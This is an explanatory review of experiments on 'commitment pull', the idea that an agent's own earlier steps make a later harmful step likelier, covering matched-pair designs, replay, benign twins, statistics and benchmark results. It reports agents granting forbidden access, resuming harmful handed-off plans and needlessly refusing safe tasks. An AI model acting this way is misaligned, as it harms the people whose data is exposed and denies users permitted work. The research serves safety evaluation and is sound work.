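# Experiments that isolate commitment pull in language-model agents

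## What is commitment pull, and what else could look like it?

A language-model agent is a language model that works in steps, calling a tool, reading the result, and repeating until the task is complete. Such an agent may carry out a harmful step partway through a task even though it would refuse the same step as an opening request. One proposed cause is commitment pull, in which the agent's own earlier steps make the next one more likely.

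Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy the permissions on its shared drive so that project teams can open their folders without asking. The agent lists the folders, closes the accounts of three people who have left, merges two duplicate staff groups, and gives the merged group access to a folder of finished project reports. All four steps are harmless. The next folder has a similar name, but it holds salary reviews and medical-leave letters, and giving the merged group access would let two hundred employees read them. Suppose the agent grants access anyway, but the same model, with the same tools, declines when a user's first message asks it to open those letters to two hundred colleagues. Having completed the first four steps may have made the agent more likely to take the fifth, but the two situations differ in several other ways, and any of them could produce the same result.

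The case is invented, but benchmarks contain similar ones. In one scenario from *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026), an agent explains a company's approval workflow, makes a legitimate edit to the policy file, hears that a release is running late, and is then asked to remove human approval from the same file. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) has an agent send a customer list to a partner when a privacy policy bars including some of the customers. Often nobody is watching when an agent reaches such a step. Lee and colleagues cite usage figures from the AI company Anthropic in which new users let a coding agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%.

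### The agent loop and the context window

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. A program called the harness assembles a text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as reading a file or running a command. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back. This loop repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of rounds.

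Codex sends the whole conversation with each request, so the server doesn't need to store it, and every prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. The model's only record of earlier steps is what the harness sends back to it, so any commitment in an agent has to work through that record. Experimenters can rewrite an agent's past by editing the record, which they can't do with a person. The exception is the model's earlier reasoning, which Codex sends back in encrypted form, so a history rebuilt from the visible text may lack something the original had.

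The context window is the maximum amount of text, counted in word fragments called tokens, that a model can handle in one call. By the fifth step of the permissions task it holds the following:

- the system prompt, with the operator's standing rules (say, that personnel records stay within the personnel department), and descriptions of the available tools
- the user's request
- the agent's own turns, meaning its messages and its tool calls
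- the tool results, such as folder listings and confirmations

Messages carry a role label, and Bolin gives the intended order of priority as system, developer, user, assistant. The agent's own turns carry the assistant label and so rank last. It would be rather odd if they could outweigh a system rule. The trajectory is the full record of a run, and the history is the part the model receives before the decision under study.

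### Refusal when the outcome is an action

In a chat, the text of a refusal is the whole outcome, but an agent also makes tool calls, which can contradict its text. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) gives the example of a model that answered a request for patient data by citing data protection protocols while it called the tool that fetches the data. An agent can also refuse too late. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that cancel a traveller's flight before discovering that no suitable replacement exists. They then report accurately that they cannot do the rebooking, but the traveller has already lost the seat.

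The relevant measure is therefore the harmful-action rate, which is the share of runs in which the agent carries out the harmful action, whatever it says about it. *Boiling the Frog* takes a similar approach, using a judge that compares the file before and after the agent's turn without access to the agent's reply. Cartagena and Teixeira count attempts, including calls that a safeguard blocks, so their rates can't be compared directly with rates of completed harm.

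A low harmful-action rate can also mean the agent was incompetent. Bisconti and colleagues separate a safety failure, in which the agent can operate its environment and does damage, from a capability failure, in which it picks the wrong tool or writes an invalid file. For example, an agent that cannot change permissions will never expose a medical letter. To tell caution from inability, an experiment needs a benign twin, a copy of the task in which the same action is harmless.

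An agent that refuses at step five must withhold the call, leave the job incomplete and report why. An agent that refuses at the start gives up less, because no work is under way.

### Commitment pull as a causal quantity

Commitment pull is the increase in harmful action that occurs because the agent took the earlier steps itself, with length, information, framing and visibility of the rules held fixed. The simplest comparison can't isolate it because it doesn't hold all of these factors fixed. That comparison is between a fresh arm, in which the agent has taken no steps before the harmful action comes up, and a mid-task arm, in which it has taken some.

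A third arm shows what is missing. Let the model see the same four steps, with the same results and the same wording of the task, but as the work of somebody else. Write $P_{\text{mid}}$, $P_{\text{fresh}}$ and $P_{\text{other}}$ for the harmful-action rates in the three arms. Then

$$P_{\text{mid}} - P_{\text{fresh}} = (P_{\text{mid}} - P_{\text{other}}) + (P_{\text{other}} - P_{\text{fresh}}).$$

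The first bracket on the right is commitment pull. The second is the effect of everything else that changed by step five. For example, if the agent exposed the records in 10% of fresh runs, 40% of mid-task runs, and 35% of runs in which another administrator did the first four steps, the raw rise would be 30 percentage points, and commitment pull would account for 5 of them. The first bracket may not be positive, because an agent that has spent four steps checking who may read what could well keep checking.

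The third arm is harder to build than the formula suggests, for two reasons. First, the agent may take steps by a senior administrator as permission, so changing the author also changes the information the agent has. Second, a step can be the agent's own because the conversation presents it that way or because the model really produced it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that grade actions for risk and correctness, varies these two things independently. If a researcher writes four steps by hand and labels them as the agent's, they are its own only in the first sense, and the experiment would miss an effect that depends on the second.

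The idea comes from research on people. Some studies have tested whether people put more into a failing course of action because they chose it themselves, and others have tested whether agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a large one. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) extends the first line of research to language models.

### The rival explanations

Commitment pull would raise the rate of harmful actions late in a task, but so would several other causes. In *Boiling the Frog*, agents complied more often with risky requests that came a few turns in than with risky requests in the first turn. But the later requests belonged to different scenarios and came with more text, more file contents and, in many scenarios, a deadline or a supervisor's wishes. Experiments need to control for at least seven rival explanations.

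- Longer context. The fifth decision follows more text than the first, and length alone can move refusal up in some models and down in others, as Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues found in *When Refusals Fail* (2025) with padding, text that lengthens the context without adding any steps by the agent.
- Instruction dilution. A rule in the system prompt stays in place while other text accumulates, and its influence fades; Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, notes that if a model spread its attention evenly, a fixed prompt's share would shrink roughly in proportion to one over the number of tokens after it. Worse, the harness may replace a long history with a summary that omits the rule altogether, which is the failure that *The Missing Boundary* (2026) documents.
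- Tool and task framing. The mid-task agent has tools at hand and a job to finish, while the fresh question may have been plain conversation. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, found that refusal drops once the tools are merely available, with no history added.
- New information. Earlier steps may have turned up a fact that the fresh arm lacks, for example a note from the head of personnel approving the access. The different decision might then be the correct one.
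- Copying of a visible pattern. Language models tend to continue what is in front of them, so a run of granted permissions makes another grant likelier no matter who made the earlier ones. The problem is acute in studies such as *History Anchors* (2026), where the history already consists of harmful steps.
- Repeated attempts. A harmful choice with a 2% chance at each decision has about a 45% chance of occurring at least once in thirty independent decisions, with no change in the agent along the way.
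- Selection. Runs that the agent refuses early never reach the late step, so the runs that do reach it are not a fair sample.

An experimenter can lengthen the context without diluting the rule by repeating the rule as the text grows, so that it keeps the same share of the context. *LongGuard* (2026) draws this distinction between length and dilution for safety classifiers, models that label text as safe or unsafe, and attributes their failures on long inputs to dilution.

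Selection is the easiest of the seven to overlook, because it can produce a large difference between the arms without changing what the agent would do when faced with the harmful action. Suppose there are 100 runs in each arm. In the fresh arm, all 100 face the harmful action and 20 carry it out. In the mid-task arm, 60 runs end before step five because the agent objects to the job and stops, and all 60 would have ended in refusal anyway. Of the remaining 40, 20 carry out the action. The rate is therefore 50% instead of 20%, even though the earlier steps did not make the agent more likely to carry out the action in any run.

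Dividing by all the runs that started brings the figure back to 20%, but then a run that crashed at step two counts as safe behaviour. Alternatively, every run can be given the same ready-made history up to step four. Every run then faces the decision, but none produced its own history. How much early dropout matters depends on the first steps of the task. Closing old accounts will put off few agents, whereas many runs will end early if the task looks suspect from its second step. Hadeliya and colleagues make a related distinction between immediate refusals and delayed ones, which come after the agent has begun to act. This distinction is worth recording in any experiment of this kind, because a single refusal rate doesn't show where in the task the runs dropped out.

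### Why the cause matters

The explanations call for different repairs. If the agent has lost track of the rule about personnel records after forty pages of folder listings, the harness can restate it shortly before the agent acts. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports that putting the rules back into a long session restores compliance, although those rules were about formatting, such as a ban on bullet points. The reminder probably has to be specific. According to *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), a generic reminder does not identify which rule from far back in the context applies, and can even increase unsafe execution.

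Restating the rule should do little against commitment pull, because by definition the effect remains when the rule is equally visible in both arms of the experiment. It is more promising to train the agent on examples in which it stops mid-task, at step five for instance, leaves the work unfinished and says so. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) recommends similar training for agents that take over an unsafe plan from another agent, so that they reject and correct it.

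The other repair is to have a model that has not seen the history review the action. Khullar and colleagues found that models often rated an action as less risky when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when it appeared in a new context. But the history also contains facts the reviewer needs. The fifth call, which gives a group access to a folder, doesn't show that the group has two hundred members or that the folder holds medical letters. The reviewer should get those facts without the record of who did the first four steps.

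## How is the same harmful action presented fresh and mid-task?

Experimenters compare the two situations using a matched pair of runs that have the same harmful action, tools and world state and differ only in their history. These pairs are fiddly to build because an agent's earlier steps change the world as well as the history. By step five of the permissions task, three accounts are gone and a merged staff group exists. If the fresh run starts from the original shared drive, the harmful call fails because there is no merged group to give access to, not because the agent is cautious.

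A finished transcript can show what accompanied a failure, but not whether it caused the failure. To test the cause, *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) proposes freezing the world partway through a run, changing only the history that the agent sees, and letting the agent continue. Few studies restore a working intermediate state and continue the same agent from it. Working from summaries of 41 papers on agent failure, one language-model coder found only one that did so, and another found three.

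### Building the pair

For the permissions task the construction has five steps.

1. Choose the harmful action and write down its exact arguments: read access, for the merged group, to the folder of salary reviews and medical-leave letters. The scoring rule should say in advance whether access for a smaller group counts.
2. Fix the tools, the system prompt, the model settings and the remaining budget of calls.
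3. Write the four harmless steps, or let the model take them, and record every call and result.
4. Freeze the run after the fourth result and before the model begins its fifth turn. If the model has already written that it will open the reviews folder next, part of the decision is in the history.
5. Restore copies of the frozen world, give each copy a different history ending in the same request, and let the agent continue.

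The shared final request in step 5 removes a difference between the two arms. Without it, a mid-task agent might reach the reviews folder by working down the list, whereas a fresh agent would have to be asked. But when both agents are asked, the experiment measures whether the agent agrees to the step, not whether it would take the step on its own while continuing the task. Wu and colleagues instead varied the current message and kept the world state, tools, system instruction and harmful target the same. The message was the harmful request in one condition and only "Continue" in the other, where it followed steps that another model had written.

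Existing software does much of this. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes a system that saves the full state just before the simulated user speaks, later reloads the tools and memory, and inserts a different user message. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, comes closer to a matched pair. In some arms, the agent learns that its code fails a test while still in the conversation where it wrote the code. In others, it learns this in a fresh conversation that starts from the exact repository state with the same budget counters. The outcome is a repair rather than a harmful action, but the same arrangement would work for both.

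### Three kinds of fresh arm

The natural way to build the mid-task arm is to keep the history as it happened. The fresh arm can be built in at least three ways, which differ in what they share with the mid-task arm.

| Fresh arm | Facts about the task | Length | Earlier calls visible | Earlier steps in the agent's own turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | missing | much shorter | no | no |
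| Request with a neutral summary | present, if the summary is complete | shorter | no | no |
| Old transcript as a document to read | present | about the same | yes, as quoted text | no |

A bare request to give a group access to a folder leaves out that the group has two hundred members, that the folder holds medical letters, and that the wider job is a legitimate tidy-up. An agent that doesn't know what the folder holds may grant access in good faith, and one that doesn't know why anybody wants access may refuse out of suspicion. In both cases, the missing facts make the fresh arm differ from the mid-task arm, but an experimenter with only these two arms would attribute the difference to the fresh agent's lack of commitment.

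A model that takes over a task can do much worse when it lacks information about the earlier work. *Do Not Restart* (2026), which studies one model taking over from another, notes that the original request or the state of the world alone may not specify what remains to be done. *Handoff Debt* (2026) measured success rates on interrupted coding tasks. When Devstral took over from Qwen after the first validation result, it succeeded 36.0% of the time with the repository alone, 45.3% with summary notes and 53.3% with the raw record of the earlier work. When Qwen took over from Qwen at the same point, the rates were 48.0%, 53.3% and 56.0%. These rates measure task completion, and refusal may respond differently, but a gap of up to 17 points from information alone is large enough to hide a modest commitment pull.

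The second kind of fresh arm replaces the earlier steps with a summary. It might say that three old accounts are closed, that the merged group has two hundred members, that this group can read the finished reports, and that the next folder contains salary reviews and medical-leave letters. It should not say who did any of this. Even an accurate summary changes emphasis. In the original run, the medical letters may be one line in a long folder listing, while the summary puts them in the last sentence before the request, where they work as a warning. This change in emphasis could lower the rate of harmful actions in the summary arm. To check for this, an experimenter can ask the model, in separate copies of both arms, what the folder holds and who belongs to the group. If the answers are much better with the summary, the two arms effectively do not have the same information.

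In the third kind, the user pastes in the whole transcript as a log and then makes the request. This keeps the facts, the wording and roughly the length, so it is the closest of the three to the arm in which someone else did the first four steps. But tool calls become quoted text, and material that was labeled as the assistant's is now in a user message, which ranks higher in OpenAI's intended order of priority for Codex.

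*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), which tests how agents respond to changes in risk, presents every history in a single prompt. The prompt contains labelled entries for the user, the agent's thoughts, the agent's actions and the environment, with an instruction to continue as that agent. The earlier steps count as the model's own only because the prompt attributes them to it. If commitment pull depends on genuine assistant turns, this format would miss some of it.

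The bare request is still worth running, since it resembles how people usually test refusal. It just can't be the only fresh arm.

### Scripted and self-produced histories

If a researcher writes the four harmless steps, every model under test gets the same history, and the researcher can choose its length. Another model can also write the steps. For *StepShield*, a benchmark for systems that monitor agents, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Claude 3 write pairs of coding runs that share a task, one faithful throughout and one that goes wrong at a marked step. They acknowledge that the thoughts and tool outputs in these runs are cleaner than those in production logs, and they defend this as a trade-off for controlling where each run goes wrong.

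In a test of commitment, the tidiness of the scripted history matters less than whether the tested model would have taken the same steps. Suppose the model would normally ask the user before merging two staff groups, but the script has it merge them without asking. A later rise in harm may then come from the model imitating that carelessness. This is a weak form of the pattern-copying problem, even though every step in the script is harmless.

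A self-produced history avoids this. The experimenter runs the model on the benign part of the job, records what it does and freezes the run at step five. The steps are then the model's own in both senses that Khullar and colleagues separated. If the service returns the model's reasoning in encrypted form, the mid-task copy must include that reasoning too. However, no two histories match. In one run the model lists every folder twice, in another it stops to ask about a group name, and in a third it notices the medical letters early and comments on them. These differences make models harder to compare.

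Selection is also a problem here, though a milder one, because only runs that reached step five can supply a frozen state. Both copies in a pair start from that state, so the runs that stopped earlier can't by themselves create a difference between the arms. But the result applies only to jobs the agent will continue to step five.

Running both kinds of history on the same frozen states would show whether the distinction matters. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose, but have not run, a similar comparison for ordinary mistakes. It would compare histories containing the agent's own errors, another agent's errors and inserted errors, matched on token count and number of turns.

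### Restoring the same world twice

Resuming copies requires replay, which means rebuilding a recorded state. A program can load a saved snapshot or rerun the recorded calls from the beginning. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a benchmark for diagnosing failed runs, reruns the calls. Its environment is deterministic, so the same calls always produce the same results, and the software checks that every observation matches the recording byte for byte before the experiment proceeds.

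*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) defines replay as reaching the same state from the same starting snapshot and the same accepted events. The model doesn't have to generate identical text. The experimenter keeps the environment's state fixed and samples the model's decision several times.

It is hard to keep the environment identical between the two runs. The checkpoints in *RippleCP* (2026), another study of coding agents, contain the workspace files and what the agent has seen, but not running processes or open tool sessions. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) lists network access among the things that can't be copied exactly, and uses a fixed mirror of software packages and recorded web responses instead. A permissions agent that looks up staff in a live directory would have the same problem if somebody joined the company between the two runs.

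Pakhomov and Nijkamp measured a less visible failure. They took 24 mid-run states from a test environment where tool calls fail at random, and had a fixed program, rather than a language model, take the remaining steps. They restored each state five times with the original run's seed, and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the saved data, confirmed that the copies matched the snapshot. The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run's continuation in 9 states when calls failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when calls failed 20% of the time. The snapshot had not recorded the run's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once it did, all the differences disappeared.

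So agreement among the copies is a poor test, and experimenters should compare at least one copy with the unedited history to the original run. It is unknown how much this matters for harmful actions. The final graded result did not differ in any of the 24 states because the program retried failed calls, but an unexpected error just before a sensitive step may change what a language model does.

It also helps to run both arms from restored copies. If the mid-task result comes from the original live run and the fresh result from a restored copy, the two also differ in whether the agent was restarted. Canale and Soulis control for this with a placebo in which they restore the state, replay the agent's original action, and let it continue five times, so that the score excludes any success due merely to a second try. In a matched pair, the mid-task copy with its history unchanged serves as the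 same control.

### What the branches are allowed to change

A fork starts several runs from one saved point, and what it measures depends on what differs between the runs. To measure commitment pull, the history must change while the environment and the request stay the same. Several safety studies fork in other ways, so they measure other things.

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which a simulated user presses an agent towards a forbidden action over many turns. It compares two branches that have the same messages, tool results and world state up to the critical decision, then differ in the action taken. In one, the agent shares a confidential report with an outside consultant. In the other, the experimenter makes it check for approval first. The comparison can show whether asking for approval would have prevented the harm, but not why the agent failed to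 ask, because the history is the same in both branches. Asif and colleagues label each branch as executed, validated by rule, or estimated, and only an executed branch resembles a run in a matched pair.

The benchmark's figures on length show the problem with unmatched comparisons. GPT-4o's unsafe completions rose from 5% of one-turn runs to 22% of full-length runs, but over the extra turns the simulated user could react to refusals, reframe the request and try again. When Asif and colleagues used a simulated user that could not see the agent's replies, the full-length rate was 11%. The user's persistence therefore accounts for an unknown part of the rise.

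Shang and colleagues edit the facts instead. They take 157 recorded runs, cut them where the risk appears or just before the risky action, and rewrite only the user's words or the environment's responses, leaving the agent's recorded thoughts and actions unchanged. In one kind of edit, they remove the safeguards that could stop an action before it takes effect, and 45 of 86 decisions that were safe in the original version became unsafe. This helps explain how agents depend on oversight, but it can't detect commitment pull because the design never changes the agent's prior steps. Reviewers of early versions also found that the unchanged steps sometimes no longer fitted the edited scene. The same mismatch can occur in a history fork. If an agent's record shows it closing accounts that the restored directory lists as active, the agent has good reason to stop, whatever its commitments.

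A clean fork does not establish causation by itself. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* notes that the study must still state how it assigned conditions, how often it repeated them, and what else could differ. *RippleCP* runs the branches in random order, which guards against bias from a hosted model or service changing between one branch and the next.

### The benign twin

An agent may take a harmful action more often mid-task because it has practiced with the tool, not because it has become less cautious. Suppose it gives a group access to the medical letters in 12% of fresh runs and 19% of mid-task runs. By step five, the mid-task agent has already used the permissions tool successfully, while the fresh agent may get the arguments wrong. A benign twin, in which the same call gives the same group access to a harmless folder, can measure how often the agent makes the call correctly in each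 arm. If the agent completes the twin in 60% of fresh runs and 95% of mid-task runs, and we assume it fumbles harmful and harmless calls equally often, then the harmful rate among competent runs would be about 20% in both arms, and practice could explain the whole rise.

Both arms should therefore include safe twins, which should differ from the harmful version as little as possible. Asif and colleagues keep the user, the file and the tool, and change the recipient from an outsider to an authorised colleague. Their results show why a low harmful rate isn't enough by itself. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the unsafe action in 4% of adversarial runs but finished only 74% of the safe twins, while Llama 3.3 70B completed the unsafe action in 7% and finished 98% of the safe twins.

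*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) includes a larger competence check. It gave 30 models unethical workplace requests in five languages and, for 11 of the requests, added a legitimate task that used the same kind of operation. The models completed 82.8% of these legitimate tasks. They acted harmfully in 9.48% of all 3,300 paired trials and in 9.92% of the trials where they had also completed the legitimate task. These rates are close, so incompetence masked very little harm in the panel as a whole.

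The check matters more for single models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both took no harmful action in 110 paired trials, but Gemini completed all 110 legitimate tasks and Claude only 61. In the other 49 trials, Claude's lack of harmful actions could reflect caution, general reluctance or an inability to make the tool call. A model that fails the legitimate task is not necessarily harmless, however. Llama 3.1 8B took 22 harmful actions, 18 of them in pairs where it had failed the legitimate task. The scoring may explain this, since a legitimate task counted only if the arguments were right, whereas a judge model decided whether an action was harmful.

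The pairs are also rather loosely matched. One compares paying an authorised invoice with paying a bribe, so the purpose and wording differ as well as the harm. Every request opened a new session, so the 9.92% corrects for competence on fresh requests but not on mid-task ones.

### Counting the pairs

With one run per arm in each of $N$ scenarios, every pair falls into one of four groups. Let $a$ be the number of pairs with harm in both arms, $b$ the induced pairs, with harm only in the mid-task arm, $c$ the suppressed pairs, with harm only in the fresh arm, and $d$ the pairs with no harm in either. Then

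$$P_{\text{mid}} - P_{\text{fresh}} = \frac{a+b}{N} - \frac{a+c}{N} = \frac{b-c}{N}.$$

Pairs in which both arms agree don't affect the difference in harmful-action rates. In a hypothetical experiment with 40 scenarios, 6 show harm in both arms, 10 only mid-task (induced), 2 only fresh (suppressed) and 22 in neither. The harmful-action rate is 16 in 40 mid-task and 8 in 40 fresh, so the difference is $(10-2)/40$, or 20 percentage points.

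Induced pairs alone are weak evidence that history affects the agent's choices, because those choices are partly random. If an agent has a 30% chance of acting harmfully in both arms of every scenario, 40 scenarios will produce on average 8.4 induced pairs and 8.4 suppressed ones, even if history has no effect. The suppressed pairs show how much of the difference between arms is noise. Randomness also makes the 45 flips under reduced oversight in Shang and colleagues' study hard to interpret as an effect size, because the count starts from decisions that were safe the first time, and some of those would have changed on a rerun with the same oversight.

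The exact McNemar test uses this idea. If the history makes no difference, a pair whose arms disagree is as likely to be induced as suppressed, like a fair coin. The test asks how often 12 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 2, in either direction:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=10}^{12}\binom{12}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{12} = \frac{2(66+12+1)}{4096} \approx 0.039.$$

That is below the usual threshold of 0.05, though not by much. With 9 induced and 3 suppressed pairs it would have been about 0.15. The size of the effect is uncertain too. The usual approximation for the standard error of a paired difference is

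$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}} = \frac{\sqrt{10.4}}{40} \approx 0.081,$$

which gives a 95% interval from about 4 to 36 points. And a small $p$ only shows that something in the history mattered. If the fresh arm was a bare request, that something could be the facts about the folder.

Repeating each scenario reduces the effect of the agent's randomness but does not add new scenarios. Suppose the experimenter runs each of the 40 scenarios ten times per arm and gets 100 induced and 20 suppressed pairs out of 400. Treating all 400 pairs as independent shrinks the interval to roughly 15 to 25 points. But if each scenario gave the same result all ten times, the repeats add no information about other scenarios, and the correct interval is still 4 to 36 points.

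The remedy is to cluster by scenario. The experimenter computes the difference between the two arms within each scenario and averages these differences. To estimate the uncertainty, the experimenter repeatedly draws whole scenarios at random with replacement, keeping all of each scenario's repeats. Shang and colleagues resample this way because their 1,249 test items come from only 157 recorded runs, and *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* clusters by repository. The cluster should be the largest unit that shares material. If ten of the forty scenarios reuse the same shared drive with different folder names, they are closer to one scenario than to ten.

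### Refusals and everything else

These calculations need a yes or no for each run, but a run without harm is not necessarily a refusal. Asif and colleagues distinguish five outcomes: safe completion, correct refusal, unsafe completion, needless refusal, and an indeterminate result where a tool or the environment failed. In their adversarial runs, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the unsafe action 2% of the time and correctly refused 78% of the time. Counting the remaining 20% as refusals would have raised its refusal rate to 98%.

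Safe completions should be reported separately because the mid-task agent has more ways to complete the task safely. It might finish the permissions job by giving access only to the personnel department, which a fresh agent may never think of because it doesn't know the groups. If both arms have the same harmful-action rate but one refuses and the other completes the task safely, the history has changed the agent's behaviour in a way that this rate doesn't measure.

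An agent can also make the harmful decision without causing the harm, for example by trying to open the medical letters but mistyping the folder name. Bonás and colleagues replayed the tool calls from their trials in a simulated company and found that about 74% of the runs with a substantive call changed something in it. Some of those calls were defensive, such as reports to a compliance team, so the figure doesn't give the failure rate of harmful attempts. It still shows that calls and their effects need separate records. Attempts are arguably the better measure of commitment pull because they are closer to the decision, as long as both arms define an attempt the same way.

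The experimenter also has to decide how long to wait for an outcome. Shang and colleagues record only the next action, and an agent that looks inside the folder first has neither refused nor complied. A longer window settles such cases but gives the agent more chances to take the harmful action. In Asif and colleagues' study, the simulated user kept up the pressure after a refusal, and 5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's initial refusals and 60% of Mistral Large 3's ended in the unsafe action. The fresh and mid-task arms should therefore get the same number of further steps and the same further messages.

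Timeouts are the most awkward case, because long histories probably cause more of them. Recording them as refusals would make the mid-task agent look safer the more often it timed out. In the 40-scenario example, suppose the mid-task run timed out in 5 of the 22 pairs without harm. Counting those runs as safe gives the original difference of 20 points. Dropping the 5 pairs gives 8 out of 35, or about 23 points. If all five agents had been about to open the folder, the difference would be 13 out of 40, or 32.5 points. Reporting the timeouts for each arm lets readers see that range.

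## How much more often do agents act harmfully mid-task?

In the clearest published comparison, agents acted harmfully 5 to 45 percentage points more often when they resumed a task than when they received the same harmful request with no prior history. But in the resumed histories, a user had already asked for the harm and an agent had already started on it, so the increase is weak evidence that harmless work makes a later harmful step more likely. Fewer studies start from harmless work, and their results are mixed.

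The distinction matters because an agent can copy or finish harmful actions already in its history. If it has only closed old accounts and merged staff groups, it has no harmful pattern to continue.

### Resuming a task that is already harmful

Wu and colleagues tested resumption with RogueHandoff-20, a benchmark of 20 scenarios in areas such as refunds, medical communication and software release. In each scenario the agent has four tools. Two inspect the case, and their results include the fact that rules out the harmful action; a third carries out that action, and the fourth completes the job safely. Scoring relies on a log of actual changes, and the agent can't edit the log.

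Each model faced every scenario once under three conditions:

- Normal task: a legitimate job, with no harmful request.
- Direct request: the user's first message asks for the harmful action, as in a bare-request fresh arm.
- Resumption: the history contains that same request word for word, followed by two inspections and the harmful tool call, which has not yet returned a result. The user's new message says only "Continue".

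A version of Qwen3.8-27B modified to refuse less wrote the resumed histories. Its harmful call never ran, so any harm in the log came from the agent under test.

| Model | Normal task | Direct request | Resumption | Rise over direct request (points) | Induced / suppressed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% | 5 | 2 / 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% | 45 | 9 / 0 |
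| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% | 30 | 7 / 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% | 35 | 7 / 0 |

Wu and colleagues ran two further tests through services that reject an unanswered tool call in the history, so they wrote the call out as text. The rate of harmful action rose from 60% to 100% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. It rose by 28 percentage points, over 18 usable pairs, for a model that a third-party service labelled GPT-5.5.

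Resumption very probably had an effect, since the six routes produced 38 induced pairs and 2 suppressed ones. The size of the effect is much less certain, because all six routes share the same 20 scenarios and the same 20 histories, with one run per condition. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 40% of direct requests through one service and 60% through another, with no history in either case. Of the four routes in the table, only DeepSeek and GLM-5.3 had a McNemar $p$ below 0.05 (0.004 and 0.016), before correction for testing several models.

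The direct request is a better baseline than normal tasks. The increase from 0–5% on normal tasks to 40–95% after resumption is larger, but it mostly compares agents that had not been asked to do harm with agents that had. Much still changes between the direct request and resumption: the harmful request is now in the past, the agent sees another model's reasoning and two inspection results, a complete harmful call is pending, and the current message is an order to continue.

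New information probably didn't cause the rise. The inspection results include the reason the action is forbidden, which should make harm less common if it has any effect. The waiting call is a bigger problem because it puts the decision being measured into the history, with the correct arguments, so the agent only has to repeat it.

Most of the tested agents had not written the earlier steps either. The exception was the modified Qwen3.8-27B, which wrote the histories and was also tested. It complied with 90% of direct requests, which left almost no room for its rate to rise mid-task.

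Wu and colleagues also cut the histories short, keeping about 25%, 50% or 75% of the earlier agent's output, to see how much an agent needs before it continues the harm. DeepSeek V4 Flash did no harm at any of these lengths, compared with harm in 85% of runs after the full history. GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in 5%, 20% and 5% of runs, compared with 40% after the full history. All six of GLM's harmful runs came from the 22 histories that ended on a complete tool call, and none came from the 38 that broke off in the middle of reasoning or text. Wu and colleagues suggest a "semantic commitment cliff", in which a fully formed action influences the next agent far more than a longer but unfinished plan.

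However, nearly all the complete calls in the shortened histories must have been harmless. If a cut fell inside a tool call, the software kept the whole call. The harmful call came last, so keeping it would have restored 100% of the output. The average share kept was 28%, 53% and 75% at the three cut points, so at most one of the 60 histories could have been complete. GLM therefore did most of its harm after histories that ended on an earlier, read-only call.

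A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that agents struggle to continue from a broken-off sentence. At the three cut points, GLM either did harm or finished the job safely in 8, 10 and 2 of 20 runs, which nearly matches the 8, 11 and 2 histories that the software had extended to a complete call. DeepSeek did neither in any of its 60 shortened runs, as 22 timed out and 38 ended with nothing settled. The low harm rates after a cut therefore partly reflect agents that did nothing. But DeepSeek was just as inactive when the history ended on a complete harmless call, so for that model the harmful call, or the reasoning just before it, probably does matter.

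Wu and colleagues list four mechanisms that would fit their results:

- Authorization laundering: the agent treats the earlier agent's plan as if somebody had approved it.
- Continuation inertia: the agent takes the next step that fits, without reopening the original decision.
- Evidence-intent binding: accurate inspection results make an invalid action seem better founded.
- Structured-action priming: a complete tool call carries more weight than the same intention in prose.

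Continuation inertia is the mechanism closest to commitment pull, but it could apply equally to steps that someone else took. Wu and colleagues propose telling the mechanisms apart with histories that keep some components and omit others.

### Harmful steps with and without an instruction to continue

*History Anchors* removes the user's harmful request and the waiting call, and keeps only harmful past steps. Each of its 100 scenarios lists three harmful actions already taken and offers four next actions, two safe (put things right, or pause and ask a reviewer) and two unsafe (continue, or go further). In one scenario, someone has joined a chat that trades leaked exam material, bought an exam packet and planned their revision around it. Seventeen models made each choice once under a neutral system prompt and once with an added sentence telling them to stay consistent with the strategy in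 the history.

After three harmful steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never chose an unsafe action under the neutral prompt. With the added sentence, they chose one in 98%, 91%, 96% and 93% of scenarios, respectively. These high rates required both the harmful steps and the sentence, because the sentence led to unsafe choices in at most 8% of scenarios for any of the 17 models when all three past steps were safe.

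The harm came from combining the history with the instruction, probably because the models used the history to interpret the instruction. After three frauds, an order to carry on as before amounts to an order to commit another. If so, the models failed to refuse a bad instruction, which is different from continuing because of their own past actions. Describing the same strategy in the system prompt and leaving out the history could test this. If the models complied about as often, the past steps would have mattered only as a description of what to do.

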